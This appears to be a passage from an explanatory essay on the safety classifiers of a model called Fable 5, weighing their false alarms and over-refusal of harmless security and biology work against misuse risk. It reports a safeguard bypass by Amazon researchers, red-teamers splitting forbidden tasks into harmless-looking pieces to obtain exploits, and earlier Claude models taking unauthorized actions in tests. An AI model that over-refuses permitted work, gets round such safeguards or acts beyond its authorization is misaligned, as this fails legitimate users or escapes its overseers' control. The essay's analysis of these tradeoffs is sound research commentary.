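*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to stop some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In terms of the smoke detector calculation, Anthropic chose a very low response threshold.

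The threshold for blocking biology questions was even lower. Fable 5 launched with almost all of them blocked because, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), misuse could be catastrophic and is hard to recognize. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a poisoner might ask for help with the same step.

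### A bypass and more false alarms

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

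According to Anthropic, the bypass provided little extra capability, because Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though it acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company had lost its newest products for almost three weeks over a miss that apparently did no damage, which gave it a strong reason to accept more false alarms.

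The blog Rentier Digital reports that BridgeMind, a benchmark project, reran its coding tests the day after Fable returned, and nine of the 12 debugging tasks went to Opus 4.8. Twelve tasks described on a personal blog are thin evidence of how often this happened, but the result is in the direction Anthropic predicted.

### Complaints and the 5% figure

Security workers had encountered the margin before then. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in early tests Fable 5 had handed his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,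 cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Anthropic says many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported this as at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable. It also noted that users had complained that Anthropic's earlier filters blocked too much.

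The complaints and the figure can both be accurate. Suppose 4% of sessions involve security or biology, and the classifiers are triggered in all of those sessions and no others. The overall rate would be 4%, yet people in those fields would hardly be able to use the model. The figure also counts sessions rather than requests and includes correct blocks, so it can't show what share of harmless requests the classifiers stopped. It predates the classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June.

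### Changes since the launch

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a version retrained on rewritten rules and detailed descriptions of harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

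The change resembles using closely matched harmless examples to reduce over-refusal. But the first classifier blocked nearly everything, so a large improvement was easy to make. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

Over-cautious health answers may be particularly bad for some users. A 2025 position paper argues that they can hurt people with anxiety or OCD, though its evidence is qualitative. They could plausibly do this by making a threat seem more likely. Someone who already suspects that her headache is a tumor may take a needless warning, or a notice that a safety system has stepped in, as a sign that she was right to worry.

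Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says its cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. In the system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, and that the classifiers will still block some harmless requests. They block them less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model from the same summer.

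Fable 5.1's classifiers got the highest possible score in Anthropic's own test of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the reduction in false alarms did not lead to more misses on that test. Part of the reduction probably comes from a change of policy rather than more accurate classifiers, since Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which are what attackers usually have when they lack the source code.

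Anthropic can examine what it turned away, unlike the fox that stops digging. To test how often the classifiers block defensive work, it used conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model judge which were purely defensive. Using Opus conversations was sensible because security workers may have stopped bringing such work to Fable, in which case a sample of Fable's own conversations would have made the safeguards look less intrusive than they are.

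When a defender and an attacker would type the same words, more data won't help, because Anthropic still wouldn't know who is asking. It now runs programs that check the identity and purpose of security and biology professionals and give them looser safeguards. As in the smoke detector example, better information can help more than a different threshold.

### How rarely the model itself refuses

Anthropic also switched off the extra classifiers and tested its models on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages. The table gives results for the model alone and for the model on Claude.ai, where it also receives Anthropic's standing instructions.

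| Model | Harmless requests refused, bare model | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests helped, bare model | Harmful requests helped, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |

On this evidence, the complaints about Fable are almost entirely about the classifiers. But Anthropic wrote the test and chose clearly harmless requests, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean the model never over-refuses. Independent tests with harder questions found much higher rates of over-refusal in earlier models. Because Anthropic graded strictly, the harmful requests in the last two columns include some that the model declined before giving related practical detail.

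Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, is the most cautious of the four with harmless requests. In a separate test of coding tasks, it refused 90.7% of malicious requests, compared with 83.6% for Opus 5, but completed 96.9% of legitimate ones, compared with 99.7%. If 1% of 10,000 requests were malicious, Sonnet 5 would refuse about seven more malicious requests than Opus 5 and fail to complete about 277 more legitimate ones. Its extra caution would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer did more than about 39 times as much damage as a failure to help. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and completed 99.0% of the legitimate ones, so most of Sonnet 5's false alarms did not make it safer.

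Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants it to have, says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. The model's own low refusal rates fit that principle well. The wide safety margin is harder to reconcile with it, but the principle doesn't rule out false alarms. It requires Anthropic to take the harm they do into account, and the company has at least acknowledged publicly that the blocks frustrate people doing legitimate work.

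### Whether the margin is worth it

A person who gained Fable's full abilities might disable a hospital's computers or make progress towards a biological weapon, and nobody could undo the result. By comparison, most harmless users whom the classifiers stop still get an answer from a capable model. Anthropic says the realistic alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while improving the classifiers. Everyone would have lost access, including the many people who never ask about security or biology.

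The margin also protects against deliberate deception, which the smoke detector calculation ignores. Unlike a predator, whose noise isn't designed to fool the animal that hears it, an attacker can reword a request until it gets through. With a wide margin, someone who gets just past the boundary will usually obtain something harmless. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Too little caution can also cause problems. According to TechSpot, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed over the summer that earlier Claude models had taken unauthorized actions against real systems during unusually permissive tests.

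Critics can reply that the margin most hinders the people who prevent attacks. Debugging and patching fix the flaws that attackers use, so a false alarm that delays this work can make an attack more likely. Attackers can also hide their purpose, while honest users tend to state theirs. Trajectory Labs' testers split forbidden tasks into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and four sessions each produced a working exploit after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Fable blocked the requests that stated the goal openly. Anthropic expects weaker models could have achieved similar results on their own, which suggests that the four exploits did little extra harm, but also that blocking such requests would have prevented little.

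Attacks that never happened are also hard to count. A year without a disaster would not show whether the safety margin had prevented one or had been unnecessary.

The *C*/*H* rule identifies the three numbers needed to settle the argument. *p* is the chance that a request in the margin comes from someone who would use the answer to do harm. *C* is what a harmless user loses by getting the substitute's answer instead of Fable's. *H* is the extra harm an attacker could do with Fable's answer, compared with using the substitute or any other available tool. Blocking is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. The figures below are invented.

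| Situation | *C* | *H* | Block if the chance of misuse is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model answers instead | $20 | $20 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Nobody answers | $200 | $20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Another model answers, and attackers have tools nearly as good as Fable | $20 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A good substitute model therefore supports arguments both for and against a wide margin. It makes false alarms less harmful, which justifies a wider margin. But if an attacker can get nearly the same help from that model, Fable's answer adds little harm, so the case for blocking is weaker. The vulnerabilities in the Amazon report seem to belong in the last row, at least on Anthropic's evidence.

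Anthropic has published how much its classifiers' false alarms have fallen, how many harmful test requests they catch and how often they block samples of defensive work. But no one appears to have published an estimate of *p*, *C* or *H* for requests in the margin, or the total number of harmless requests that the classifiers stop in ordinary use. Uncertainty about *H* doesn't by itself justify caution, because overestimating the harm can be the larger mistake when danger is rare, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how rare misuse in the margin is.
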